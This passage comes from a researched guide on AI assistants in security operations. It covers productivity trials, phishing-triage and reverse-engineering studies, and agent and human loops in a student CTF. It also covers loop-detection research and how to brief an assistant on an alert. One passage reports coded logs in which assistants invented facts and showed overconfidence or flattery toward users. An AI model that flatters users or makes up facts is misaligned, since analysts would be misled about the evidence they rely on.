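AI assistance improved accuracy more for novices, who scored 35% higher on the multiple-choice questions, than for professionals, who scored 7% higher. The only significant slowdown was among professionals on the response task. Edelman and colleagues think this happened because the assistant often took more than 20 seconds to open, and this was by far the shortest task without it. A fixed delay can cancel out the benefit of AI on quick tasks, which make up a lot of triage.

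The comparison "at equal accuracy" needs some care because it depends on a statistical model as well as measured times. Many novices without the assistant gave up and guessed, which is fast, so the researchers sensibly estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the assisted group's scores. Novices with the assistant thought it had saved them 38 minutes, but the control group finished only five minutes later. Part of that difference may be a real saving, because the novices may have been imagining how long equally good work would take. Edelman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people sharply overestimated the saving.

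The quality measure for the summaries also favours the assistant. A language model checked each summary for 15 key facts but was not asked to look for claims the evidence didn't support, so a summary with invented details could score as well as an accurate one.

Ndichu and colleagues rightly classify this work as an unblinded vendor evaluation (participants knew whether they had the assistant) that nobody has independently replicated. However, their survey lists a 7% gain in accuracy and a 46.2% gain on incident summaries as the novices' results, while the white paper reports them for the professionals. Anyone citing a trial's results for one skill group should check the original report.

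Microsoft later tested a similar assistant on IT administration. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, gave 181 freelancers tasks such as working out why a user could not sign in. Those with the assistant scored about 35% higher and needed about 30% less time at equal accuracy. The estimated benefit was larger for less experienced people, but the difference was not statistically significant. A quarter of the control group said they had used another AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. The trial allowed this, so it measured what Microsoft's assistant added to whatever people already used, rather than the effect of having AI compared with having none.

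#### Alert triage

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the most relevant trial for a SOC and has the most impressive headline result. It tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees report as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, each of which judged 25 emails. The control group saw its emails in random order. The second group saw the emails the agent considered malicious first, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. The third group saw emails in the same order as the second but did not know an agent was involved.

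Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. But they were not significantly faster on individual emails, averaging 50.5 seconds per email compared with 56.9 in the control group (*p* = 0.47). Most of the gain (83%) comes from assuming that analysts skip the emails the agent judged harmless. Analysts in the trial reviewed those emails, and Bono calculated the effect of skipping them.

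As a rough example, suppose 12 of 100 emails are malicious. An unaided analyst spends a minute on each and catches 79% of the malicious ones, or about 9.5 in 100 minutes. An analyst who sees only the 12, and spends a minute and a half on each, catches 88%, or about 10.6 in 18 minutes. The second analyst finds malicious emails about six times as fast, despite spending longer on each email.

The size of the gain therefore depends on how often the agent is right and how rare malicious emails are. The agent made no mistakes on the emails Bono collected. When he assumed that it missed 20% of malicious emails, that 20% of its malicious verdicts were wrong, and that 20% of all emails were malicious, the gain fell from 6.5 times to 3.1 times. A team considering such a system should measure these rates on its own email before expecting a particular gain.

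Bono also gave some emails false verdicts to test what happens when the agent is wrong. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed it, compared with 17% of the control group. Bono uses this to argue against showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared, because they would mostly agree with it anyway. One could equally conclude that a second look by an analyst who has already seen the verdict is a weak safeguard.

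He found no such effect for false alarms. Analysts with the agent wrongly confirmed 54% of them, compared with 48% in the control group, and he concludes that they did not simply accept malicious verdicts without question. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the trial can't rule out a substantial effect.

#### Reverse engineering

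*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is the main controlled study of reverse engineering. Researchers at Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the French research school EURECOM ran it, rather than a vendor. They recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each participant analysed two programs and had a language model for one of them, chosen at random, so the study could compare people of the same skill with and without AI. Participants could choose among several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

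The participants explained in writing how each program worked, and two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8. The main measure was the score divided by minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded averages (*p* = 0.03). The researchers found no significant change for experts.

The measure combines speed and understanding, so someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a better rate than someone who scores 6 in 75, although the second person understands much more. The finding that assisted novices matched experts rests on the lack of a significant difference between them, which is weak evidence in a group of 24 that the two were equal. The pattern is still plausible, because the models helped people recognise standard algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast, which is more useful to someone who doesn't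 already know them, and false claims by the model about vulnerabilities sometimes misled the experts.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), another controlled study, found that a language model improved accuracy. With its help, 34 participants raised fewer false alarms about phishing, and 24 others missed fewer intrusions. Some of the improvement remained when people went back to working alone, which suggests they had learnt something.

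None of the trials that separated people by skill found that the less skilled lost time with AI. If anything, they gained more, and the clear slowdowns were among Microsoft's professionals and METR's experienced developers. This counts against Hack The Box's explanation of its 12.5% figure but doesn't refute it, because the novices in these trials mostly used assistants that answered one request at a time. They did not have to supervise an agent that could run for hours, where a lack of oversight would probably waste the most time.

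### Running a trial on your own team

A team that runs its own trial avoids most of the guesswork about whether someone else's result applies. SOC managers also have an advantage over METR because their tickets arrive in a queue. Analysts don't have to choose which ones to include, and nobody can hold back the tasks on which AI helps most.

1. Choose one common type of ticket, such as reported phishing emails or suspicious sign-ins. Leave out anything that might need an immediate response. Before starting, write down which tickets count, what a finished ticket must contain and how long the trial will run.
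2. Have the analyst read the ticket and predict how long it will take with AI and without it.
3. Assign the ticket at random only after recording the prediction. A shuffled list with equal numbers of "AI" and "no AI" for each analyst works well, as long as the analyst can't see the next entry. Assigning tickets instead of people means that each analyst serves as their own comparison.
4. Decide what the unaided condition allows. If analysts may still ask ChatGPT or read AI summaries in a search engine, the trial measures only what the new assistant adds to them.
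5. Start the clock when the analyst begins work and stop it when the ticket is ready to close. Include time spent writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and correcting it. If someone has to reopen the ticket later, add that time too. Ask analysts to work on one trial ticket at a time, or to log their active minutes if they can't.
6. Set a time cap, for example 60 minutes. When a ticket reaches it, stop the clock and let the analyst finish in any way that works. Record the ticket as unfinished and count it as 60 minutes, as in the capped mean used for the invented contest above.
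7. Keep every ticket in the condition to which it was assigned, even if the analyst ignored the assistant. Analysts will tend to drop it when it is performing badly, and moving those tickets to the unaided group would make AI look better than it is.
8. Ask a colleague who doesn't know which tickets used AI to check a sample of the verdicts. Real intrusions are rare, so mix in some old tickets with known answers that the analysts have not seen.
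9. At the end, ask each analyst how much time AI saved or cost overall, before showing anyone the results.

The team then compares the mean capped time, the share of tickets finished and the share of correct verdicts between the two conditions, and reports each difference with its confidence interval. It also compares the predictions and final estimates with the measured times to see how far it can trust its own impressions in future.

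The number of tickets needed depends on how much their times vary. A common rule of thumb is

*n* ≈ 16 × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

where *n* is the number of tickets in each condition, *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of the times, a measure of their spread, and *δ* (delta) is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is *δ*.

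Suppose tickets take 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20. To detect a reduction of 6 minutes, or 20%, the team needs 16 × 20² ÷ 6², or about 178 tickets in each condition and 356 in total. Six analysts handling ten such tickets each per week would need about six weeks. Detecting a reduction of 3.75 minutes, or 12.5%, would take about 910 tickets in total.

Adjusting for the predictions can reduce the number of tickets needed, because they explain part of the variation between easy and hard tickets. If they correlate with the actual times at 0.6, about as well as the METR developers' forecasts did, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance. The team then needs about 114 tickets in each condition instead of 178, and the trial takes about four weeks.

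A pilot with 40 tickets in each condition is useful for finding problems with the procedure, but too small for deciding whether to buy the assistant. With the same spread of times and no adjustment, its margin of error is about 9 minutes either way. If the pilot showed a saving of 6 minutes, the true effect could be anywhere from 15 minutes saved to 3 minutes lost.

Finding out whether AI helps junior analysts less than senior ones is much harder. Even if each group handles half of the tickets, detecting a 6-minute difference between the two groups' savings takes four times as many tickets, about 1,420 without adjustment. It also takes more than six analysts, since three people are too few to represent all junior staff. A small team can still look at each analyst's results, but it should treat a surprising one as a reason to sit with that person and watch them work.

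The team should record which model and settings it uses and keep them fixed until the trial ends. If the vendor replaces the model partway through, the team should analyse the tickets from before and after the change separately. A set of old tickets with known answers makes the next version easier to test, provided the analysts haven't seen those tickets before.

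## Recognising an unproductive loop

A timed trial can show that an assistant slowed a team down, but finding out how requires reading the logs. Tang and colleagues read the logs of both the chat users and the autonomous agents in their campus competition.

### What the researchers recorded

Of the 95 people in the 24-hour competition, 41 took part in the study. All but one were university students, and 17 had never entered a CTF before. They used CTFriend, a chat assistant the researchers built around three Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. It saved 2,299 messages from 38 participants in 168 chat logs.

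One trained coder took more than 170 hours to label the messages for 72 kinds of behaviour, such as handing over a whole challenge or rejecting a suggested command. After a 21-day break, the coder relabelled 50 of the logs, and the two passes had an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. The coder was fairly consistent, but a second person might have chosen different labels.

The person who wrote the challenges also read 15 logs. Six came from participants in intermediate and high-scoring teams, so they offer little evidence about the weakest participants. The other nine showed three agents failing the same three challenges. These nine logs help show how agents fail, but not how often they loop.

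### Loops in the agent

An agent can keep retrying one wrong idea in different forms. In one challenge, Claude Code had to write a program that solved a word problem, but it misunderstood the description. When its program failed, it kept rewriting the same logic in different code until it ran out of time, and never changed its reading of the task. This kind of loop is hard to spot because every attempt looks new. The sign is that each attempt is expected to work for the same reason as the last.

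An agent can also discard its progress and start over. Tang and colleagues often saw agents using Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the three models, reread the instructions and files and repeat their initial survey of the challenge. The researchers don't explain why. The earlier findings may have dropped out of the context, or the model may have failed to use them. Someone watching would see the agent look up facts it had already found.

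The spending figures suggest that little except the budget stopped these runs. With Haiku 3.5, one agent solved none of the reverse engineering or web challenges and spent an average of $9.00 on each, its entire allowance for three attempts. It also spent more than three hours on each one.

A third way to waste a run is to keep trying to fix an environment that the agent cannot fix. In one case, a program needed a graphical display, but the agent's machine had only a command line. The agent used up its budget trying to run the program, although it could have studied the code without running it, as it did later when a person redirected it. Each error message gives the agent something plausible to fix, so the log shows plenty of activity, but the recent steps all concern missing software, permissions or connections rather than the original question. In a SOC, an agent might spend its whole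 run trying to open a log archive that its account has no right to read.

Similarly, *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of programming agents that work through a command line, found that they typically continue after an error that leaves them no way to succeed. It recommends confirming the cause of an error before continuing to repair it.

Tang and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the environment affected the agents' performance. They blame it for the agents' failure on two of the three challenges reviewed, but conclude that environment problems did not affect performance overall.

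### Loops in the person

Before the competition, most participants said they preferred to understand a command before running it. In practice, even those who knew a lot about security and AI usually ran it at once and pasted back the result. Participants took a median of 23 seconds to return the output, including the time the command took to run. When the assistant proposed a next step they hadn't asked for, those who approved it took a median of 14 seconds to do so.

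The reported rejection rate of under 1% is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' counts of 23 rejections and 520 suggested commands and scripts, which give a rate of about 4%. The lower figure probably uses a different denominator. Rejections were rare either way, although a chat log doesn't show when a person silently ignores a bad command.

Relaying commands quickly isn't a loop in itself, and it saves time if the assistant is on the right track, but nobody notices when it isn't. The visible sign is a series of messages that contain almost nothing but tool output. The coder found 407 such messages.

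Other loops began with too little context. On harder challenges, the expert thought that participants who knew little about security fell into "rabbit holes". They left something important out of their first message, the assistant chose a wrong approach, and they kept refining it. Their requests then got worse, and the assistant's suggestions became less useful in turn. Some participants repeatedly asked for explanations or just told it to "give the flag". The coder rated 537 of 1,430 prompts (38%) as low quality because they gave little or no information, context or constraints.

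Programmers can have the same difficulty. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), participants used a language model to fix faulty programs and a separate tool to check each fix. When a suggested fix failed, some submitted small variations without working out why it had failed. Another participant tried the model's suggestions one by one and would have reached the correct one by continuing, but gave up first.

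The lowest-scoring teams and those with the least security knowledge often did what Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". They gave the assistant the whole challenge, disliked the answer, and gave it the whole challenge again in the same conversation without adding instructions. Among these teams, 23% of full handovers were followed by another for the same challenge. The researchers compare this to a slot machine, because each try takes little effort and might work. That is their interpretation of the logs, and they did not measure participants' motives.

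According to the main text, answer shopping succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall. But the 13% is labelled "Del2Fail", which an appendix defines as the share of repeated delegations that occurred in the same task as a failure. If the appendix is right, the 13% is a failure rate and doesn't show that answer shopping worked badly. The researchers probably meant a success rate, which fits their argument better.

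The comparison is still rough because the 27% excludes tasks with an unknown outcome, which made up a third of the tasks the coder labelled, while the 13% may include them.

### How the person and the assistant keep each other stuck

These habits can combine, as in this invented SOC case. An alert reports a suspicious sign-in at 14:05 local time, but the logs use a clock two hours behind.

1. The analyst pastes in the alert and asks the assistant to find the sign-in, without mentioning the time difference.
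2. The assistant suggests a search of the logs around 14:05. It returns nothing.
3. The analyst pastes back the empty result without comment. Nothing in the context casts doubt on the time, so the assistant suggests another spelling of the username.
4. That search is also empty. The context now contains two failed searches of the same hour, and the assistant's next suggestion follows the pattern, with a different network address but the same hour.
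5. The analyst approves each step within seconds and doesn't notice what the searches have in common.
6. After several more, the analyst types "just tell me if it's malicious". This adds no new facts, so the assistant guesses or returns to an earlier search.
7. The analyst pastes in the original alert again. The failed searches are still in the context, and the time difference is still missing.

The analyst could break the loop by finding one known event in both systems and comparing its timestamps. The assistant could also ask which time zone the logs use. An agent that ran its own searches could make the same mistake without anyone relaying information to it, and would probably make it faster.

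Tang and colleagues saw each of these habits in their logs but did not measure how often one led to the next. They found that lower-scoring teams handed over larger and vaguer tasks as the competition went on and the challenges got harder. Higher-scoring teams tended to try full delegation early and then break the remaining work into smaller pieces.

### Why agents repeat themselves

Agents sometimes loop because they lose the record of what they have done. Long tasks produce more text than fits in the context, so agent software often replaces earlier steps with a summary. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of these summaries on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. It counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a call and got the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped on 29.0% of tasks with its full history, and on 57.3% when the software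 summarised the history after about 3,000 words.

To check the cause, the researchers copied 300 of these histories and deleted the latest completed call and its result from each copy. The model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples when this record was missing and in 3.3% when it was present. Missing records explain only part of the looping, though. Even with its full history, the model looped on more than a quarter of tasks, so it often failed to use a record that it had.

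A record of a failure can also encourage an agent to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely a model was to write a particular faulty call before and after seeing it fail. The measure is

*G* = log *P*(call | context before) − log *P*(call | context after)

where *P* is the probability that the model writes the call. If the model learns from the failure, *G* is positive. It was negative for all six models tested. When Gumaan compared four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

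Most of this effect (83%) came from having the text of the failed call in the context, regardless of the error message's content. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call did not help. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that security teams use.

These two studies seem to disagree, since a record prevented repeats in one and encouraged them in the other. This is probably because Chen and colleagues used calls the model had chosen itself, so without the record it was in the same position as before and often made the same choice. Gumaan supplied faulty calls that the models would rarely have written unprompted, so seeing one gave them something new to copy. He also found that deleting a failed attempt and retrying from the original context produced more exact repeats than any other method he tested.

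That conflicts with the advice in *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) to clear the context before every retry. Yang's main evidence is a programming agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would solve 1 − (1 − 0.761)³, or 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the context. But the tasks that remain after one failure are harder than average, which could produce the same shortfall. Yang found even larger shortfalls over five attempts in two systems that started afresh each time.

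Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that errors lead to more errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of the earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model had in its context, the less accurate it was at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Many current models also reason first, so this cause probably matters less than it did in 2025.

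Sometimes an agent's failed actions give it no new information. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model had to open a mechanical puzzle. A failed move did not change the puzzle, so the model saw the same situation again and often tried the same moves until its budget ran out.

An endless loop can also be an ordinary programming fault, which a better model won't fix. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes agent software that feeds each result into another step without an effective limit on turns, time or money.

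### How software detects loops

The simplest loop detectors work by counting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a cap on the total number of steps, a check for repeated identical calls, and a check for whether anything has changed in the last few steps. A step cap eventually stops any runaway agent, but it can also stop a long task that isn't looping.

Chen and colleagues compare results as well as calls. If *a*ₜ is the call at step *t* and *o*ₜ is its result, they treat the step as a loop when

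(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) for some earlier step *i*

so a repeated call that returns something new doesn't count. OpenHands, a platform for programming agents, is more patient and treats an agent as stuck after the same call has returned the same result four times in a row.

An agent may also go round in a longer circle. *TIDE* (2026) covers this case by tracking the situations an agent passes through. Returning to an earlier situation once is acceptable, because the agent may then try another route. It becomes a loop if the agent immediately repeats the same circuit. The loop ratio is

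loop ratio = actions spent repeating a circuit ÷ total actions

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions. In three of them, it opens a log, applies a filter that finds nothing, and returns to the list of logs. If it then repeats those three actions twice, six of the 20 actions are redundant and the loop ratio is 30%.

These methods would miss some of the loops in the campus competition, because the program's text changed each time Claude Code rewrote it, and an agent repairing its environment may try a new fix at every step. A person or another model has to judge whether the attempts share a mistaken assumption, though that model can be wrong too. *Wink* (2026), a system for programming agents, includes repetitive reasoning in its definition of a loop. According to *Sentry* (2026), Wink uses a language model to watch the agent and suggest corrections, while other systems rely on fixed rules or try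 to predict failure from a partial run.

A detector that reacts to the first repeat would interrupt agents that were about to recover. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. On easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro looped 13% of the time but recovered in 62% of those cases. On the hardest tasks, several models returned to the same page six or more times without finishing. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for errors in general, with agents recovering from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones.

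Looping is a warning sign that a run may fail. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the runs in which it didn't. This doesn't prove that looping caused the failures, since a hard task could lead to both.

The researchers then trained models to avoid loops, which gives a better idea of how loops affect performance. Qwen3-8B's average number of steps fell from 15 to 4.7, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so loops had mostly wasted steps on tasks it would have failed anyway. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

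### Hard cases

Some repetitive work looks like an unproductive loop but isn't, and a few cases test the definition.

An exhaustive search can make progress even when it finds nothing. If an agent is searching 40 log sources for a suspicious address and the first 39 come up empty, each result has still left one fewer source to check. The search would become a loop if the agent lost its list and started again, or if it kept going after learning that the logs covered the wrong dates. Even a search that makes steady progress may not be worth finishing. For example, checking 3,000 devices at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

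**Repeated attempts in fresh contexts.** An analyst might ask the same question in five separate conversations and compare the answers. It makes more sense to treat them as one attempt than as a loop, provided that the analyst decides on the number beforehand and has a way to recognise a good answer. A strict reading of the definition would still call them a loop, because no attempt changes the next one. If each conversation had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 67% of the time. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because the same gap in the model's knowledge can make all five fail. One of the systems in Yang's paper solved 33.2% of tasks with one attempt and 49.5% with five fresh ones, while independence would predict 86.7%. Answer shoppers lose some of even this smaller benefit, because they keep their earlier attempts in the same conversation.

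An agent can look stuck when it is waiting for a slow tool. For example, an agent might start a search of 30 days of logs, which normally takes 20 minutes, and check every minute whether it has finished. If every check returned "running", the agent would count as stuck after four minutes under the OpenHands rule, although the search was advancing the task. Including the number of records searched in the status message would prevent this, because each check would return something new. If that number stops rising, or the search takes far longer than usual, someone should check whether the tool has failed.

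Analysts working without AI can also get stuck in unproductive loops, such as running the same search twice or spending an afternoon on a bad theory. A loop in an AI-assisted team's logs therefore doesn't show that AI slowed the team down.

Tang and colleagues' study shows that loops happen and what they look like, but it had no unaided control group, so it can't show whether people lose or save time overall compared with working alone. Someone who spent an hour in a loop with the assistant might have been stuck for three hours without it, or might have moved on after ten minutes to a challenge they could solve.

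Its participants were also mostly students with little at stake, who used models from late 2025 or earlier. Professionals may check commands more carefully, and newer models may get stuck in different ways.

### Signs of a loop

During a long attempt, it helps to ask what the last step revealed and what will change because of it. Any of the following suggests that nobody has a good answer:

- The same command returns the same result, and there was no reason to expect a different one.
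- The wording or code changes between attempts, but the assumption behind it doesn't.
- The agent rereads its instructions or looks up facts that it has already found.
- The last several steps were all about permissions, missing software or connections.
- The person pastes back output without comment and can't say what the last command was for.
- Requests are getting vaguer, such as "try again" or "just give me the answer".
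- Someone submits the whole task again in the same conversation without adding any facts.
- The log keeps growing, but nobody has added anything to the case notes.

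## Briefing the assistant: security knowledge and AI fluency

Many of the loops in the campus competition began with a first message that left out information the assistant needed. Writing a better message takes domain expertise to know which facts matter and AI fluency to turn them into a task the assistant can do. Tang and colleagues compared participants' scores with their self-reported domain expertise and AI fluency.

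### Four combinations of skill

| Security knowledge | Experience with AI | Result in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Generally the highest scores |
| Low | High | 64% reached intermediate or high scores, and 91% solved more than one challenge |
| High | Low | Two of three people solved one challenge or none |
| Low | Low | 85% solved one challenge or none |

The results suggest that AI fluency can partly make up for missing security knowledge, and that security knowledge helps little without AI fluency. But the second conclusion is based on three people, two of whom scored low. If one of those two had done slightly better, most of the group would have solved several challenges.

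The other groups were small too. Tang and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but 64% and 91% match 7 and 10 people out of 11, and 85% matches 11 out of 13. With 7 out of 11, the true share could plausibly be from about 35% to 85%.

These sizes also conflict with the researchers' table of participants, which lists 22 people with little security knowledge and 22 with little AI experience. If three of the 22 with little AI experience knew security well, the other 19 were low in both. Only three people would then be low in security and high in AI, and 64% of three people is not a whole number. The researchers may have used different cutoffs between high and low in the two places.

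Self-reports are another weakness. Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach in the logs was to hand it the whole challenge. People also counted as experienced with AI if they had already solved many security challenges with it, so it would be surprising if they did badly.

### What the successful participants wrote

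Participants with more AI experience used a recognisable prompting strategy in 66% of cases, compared with 23% for less experienced participants. The more experienced group also succeeded in 62% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for the less experienced group. The most common strategy was to work through a challenge with the assistant in several logical steps.

The less experienced participants also ran into more AI errors, such as invented facts and faulty reasoning (42% against 17%). Nearly all the refusals (91%) were in their logs. One participant asked for a target's social security number, and the assistant declined. Tang and colleagues conclude that much of the frustration participants reported may have come from how they used the assistant.

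The figures don't prove that better prompts caused the better results, though that is plausible. If only three people knew security but not AI, 16 of the 19 AI-fluent participants also knew security, and that security knowledge may explain much of their success.

One team's logs allow a more direct comparison. On a hard challenge involving unfamiliar hardware, the team asked pointed questions that drew on its own knowledge. It solved the first part and got further than any autonomous agent. On an easier coding challenge, the same team only pasted in the description, and the assistant did no better than the agents, which had all failed. These are only two logs from different challenges, but the same people got better results when they contributed more.

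According to the person who wrote the challenges, knowledgeable participants told the assistant what they were thinking, including possible explanations and what they had noticed so far. They also gave it facts it couldn't see, such as error messages and details of the machine they were using. One high-scoring team mentioned that a server seemed to delay its replies on purpose.

People without that knowledge can ask the assistant for it. User 21, a participant who reported no experience in any of the competition's subjects, repeatedly asked the assistant for information and used the answers to give it new tasks. User 21 solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among participants with no experience. Afterwards, User 21 said the hardest part had been not knowing what to ask.

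A larger study of security students also links better questions to better results. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 309 students through a 15-week university course with an AI tutor. The tutor used GPT-4o, with instructions to guide students instead of giving them answers. It automatically received each student's latest file and recent commands, so students rarely had to supply that context.

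The researchers sorted conversations by style. In "proactive" conversations, students tended to start with a focused question and used further questions to direct the work. In "reactive" ones, they tended to start out confused and repeatedly submitted code and errors. Students in proactive conversations completed at least as many challenges as those in reactive ones in all nine parts of the course. The gap was under 1% on introductory material and 14.3% on the most advanced. Reactive conversations were also about twice as likely to include a direct request for the solution (25.8% against 11.8%).

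Nobody assigned students to a conversation style, though. A student who already half understands a challenge will ask a better question and is also more likely to finish. The researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between students, but it could not fully separate conversation style from how well the student understood that particular challenge.

Some evidence suggests that briefing matters less than these studies indicate. The best autonomous agent in the campus competition would have placed second among the human teams, although its developers had told it only to "solve the challenge". But a CTF challenge comes with most of the information needed to solve it. Investigating a security alert often requires facts that aren't in any log, such as that an employee is on holiday or that a colleague set up a new server yesterday.

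### A suspicious sign-in, briefed badly and well

Suppose an alert reports that Maria Costa, who works in finance, signed in from Manchester at 08:32 and from Lisbon at 09:12. Nobody can travel that far in 40 minutes. An analyst pastes the alert into the assistant and writes:

> Impossible travel alert for Maria Costa. Is this malicious?

With so little information, the assistant may answer that a virtual private network (VPN) often causes such alerts by making a person's traffic appear to come from somewhere else. This is true in general, but it doesn't show what happened to Costa's account.

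A better briefing might read:

> **Goal:** Find out whether someone other than Maria Costa used her account this morning.
>
> **Evidence:** I've attached the alert, her sign-in records for the last 30 days and a list of her registered devices. The alert uses UK summer time, and the logs are one hour behind it. Both sign-ins passed the second security check.
>
> **Possible explanations:** (a) She has a private VPN on her phone. (b) Someone has taken over her account. (c) The location database is wrong about the Lisbon address. Start with the device behind the Lisbon sign-in, because a registered phone would make (b) less likely.
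>
> **Ruled out:** Her manager says she isn't travelling. Our company VPN has no servers in Portugal.
>
> **Permitted actions:** You may search the sign-in, email and device logs. Don't disable the account, reset the password or contact anyone.
>
> **Done when:** You can identify the device behind the Lisbon sign-in and list what that session did, quoting a log entry for each point. If the logs can't show this, name the missing record and stop.

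Stating the goal stops the assistant from answering an easier question, such as what an impossible travel alert is or how often these alerts are harmless. It also helps the analyst decide what to ignore. A long description of Portuguese internet providers might be accurate, but it wouldn't show who used the account.

The evidence leaves the assistant with less need to guess. In the campus competition, the researchers' coder found 182 cases in which the assistant made up information that was neither in the conversation nor reasonably inferred from it. The note about the clocks prevents an hour of searches at the wrong time, like those in the invented loop above. But more evidence isn't always better. Thirty days of Costa's sign-ins show what is normal for her. Adding everyone else's would make the two that matter hard to find.

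Listing several explanations makes the assistant less likely to settle on the first plausible one and keep refining it. An analyst who writes only "I think she's using a VPN" invites agreement, and the coder recorded 66 cases of overconfidence or flattery. Naming a fact that would distinguish between the explanations, such as the device in the briefing, also helps by giving the assistant a useful first step.

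The list of what has been ruled out saves the assistant from repeating work. It should include the reasons, because some are weaker than others. For example, Costa may have flown to Lisbon last night without the manager knowing, while a colleague in Manchester used her laptop. If the other explanations fail, the analyst can go back and recheck the weaker reasons.

The limits on actions are meant to stop the assistant from locking Costa out during a payment run or alerting an intruder too early. But a written instruction is a weak safeguard, so the assistant's account should also lack permission to make those changes.

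Without the last part, the assistant may stop at a confident verdict that nobody can check, or keep searching long after it has found the answer.

A briefing like this may take five minutes to write, which is too long for a ticket that an analyst can close by hand in ten. Teams can save time by writing the standard parts once for each type of alert, including the permitted actions, the clock settings and the definition of done. The analyst then adds only the details of the case. Starting a new conversation for each case also helps, because facts from one case can otherwise end up in another. In the campus competition, only people with little AI experience worked on several challenges in one conversation, although the researchers had told everyone not to.

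Writing the briefing takes security knowledge. A new analyst may not know that the device matters, or that passing the second security check doesn't prove it was Costa who signed in. That analyst can begin as User 21 did, by asking what could cause two sign-ins from distant places within such a short time, and which records would tell the causes apart. The answer supplies most of the missing explanations, but the analyst still has to check which ones fit the company's network.

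### Whether people learn while the assistant works

Asking the assistant for missing knowledge works well in the long run only if people learn from the answers, and Hack The Box doubts that they do. In its NeuroGrid briefing, it warns of a "productivity illusion" among early-career staff, who complete more work with AI but lack the knowledge to verify it. It calls the result "higher apparent output without genuine skill development".

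This is an interpretation, since nobody tested what NeuroGrid's participants knew before or afterwards. The 12.5% slowdown that Hack The Box links to the illusion doesn't support it either, because how long someone takes on a task doesn't show how much they learned from it.

#### Six years of student competitions

*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It compares results from 2021 to 2026 in picoCTF, a large annual CTF for students. The researchers work at CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon University security institute that runs the competition.

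In 2026, every team ranked sixth to fiftieth solved all the hard challenges. In earlier years, teams with those ranks solved 71% to 92% of them. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

Returning participants appeared less likely to improve after 2023. Among 800 people who competed in 2021 and again in 2022, 84% improved their percentile, the share of the field they beat. Among 3,824 people whose second competition came after 2023, 41% did. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later group may have relied on AI without developing their own skills.

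The comparison can't show this because CyLab has no record of who used AI. The researchers infer its influence from the timing and from finding no better explanation after considering easier challenges, leaked answers and stronger entrants. That is reasonable evidence that AI changed the competition, but it doesn't show how AI affected any particular person's learning.

A percentile also depends on how everyone else performs. Someone could solve 10 challenges one year and beat 60% of the field, then solve 14 the next year but beat only 50% because the newcomers are better. Their percentile would fall even though they had improved. Ties at the top are another problem, since the top fifty teams all finished with the same score in 2026.

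The two groups of returning participants probably differed as well. The earlier group comes from a single pair of years, and Kearns and colleagues think the later one included a broader range of people. They acknowledge that their data cannot confirm a loss of skill. In a shorter summary, however, they say the data show that people can now "get the right answer without building the skill", even though the competition recorded right answers and never tested the skill.

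Testing it would require a setting where people can't use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on maths problems, found that after ChatGPT's release, students under supervision retained less of the kind of material that AI can easily answer. Without supervision, they appeared to retain more, probably because they could use AI during the test.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and compares their records with results from contests that prohibit it. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI tended to improve more slowly on the site, but this pattern didn't appear among users who had qualified for elite contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of those contests, those who had shifted further towards AI-style practice tended to get better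 results without AI. The study suggests that people who use AI to support their practice are more likely to qualify than those who use it to replace practice.

#### Controlled studies of learning

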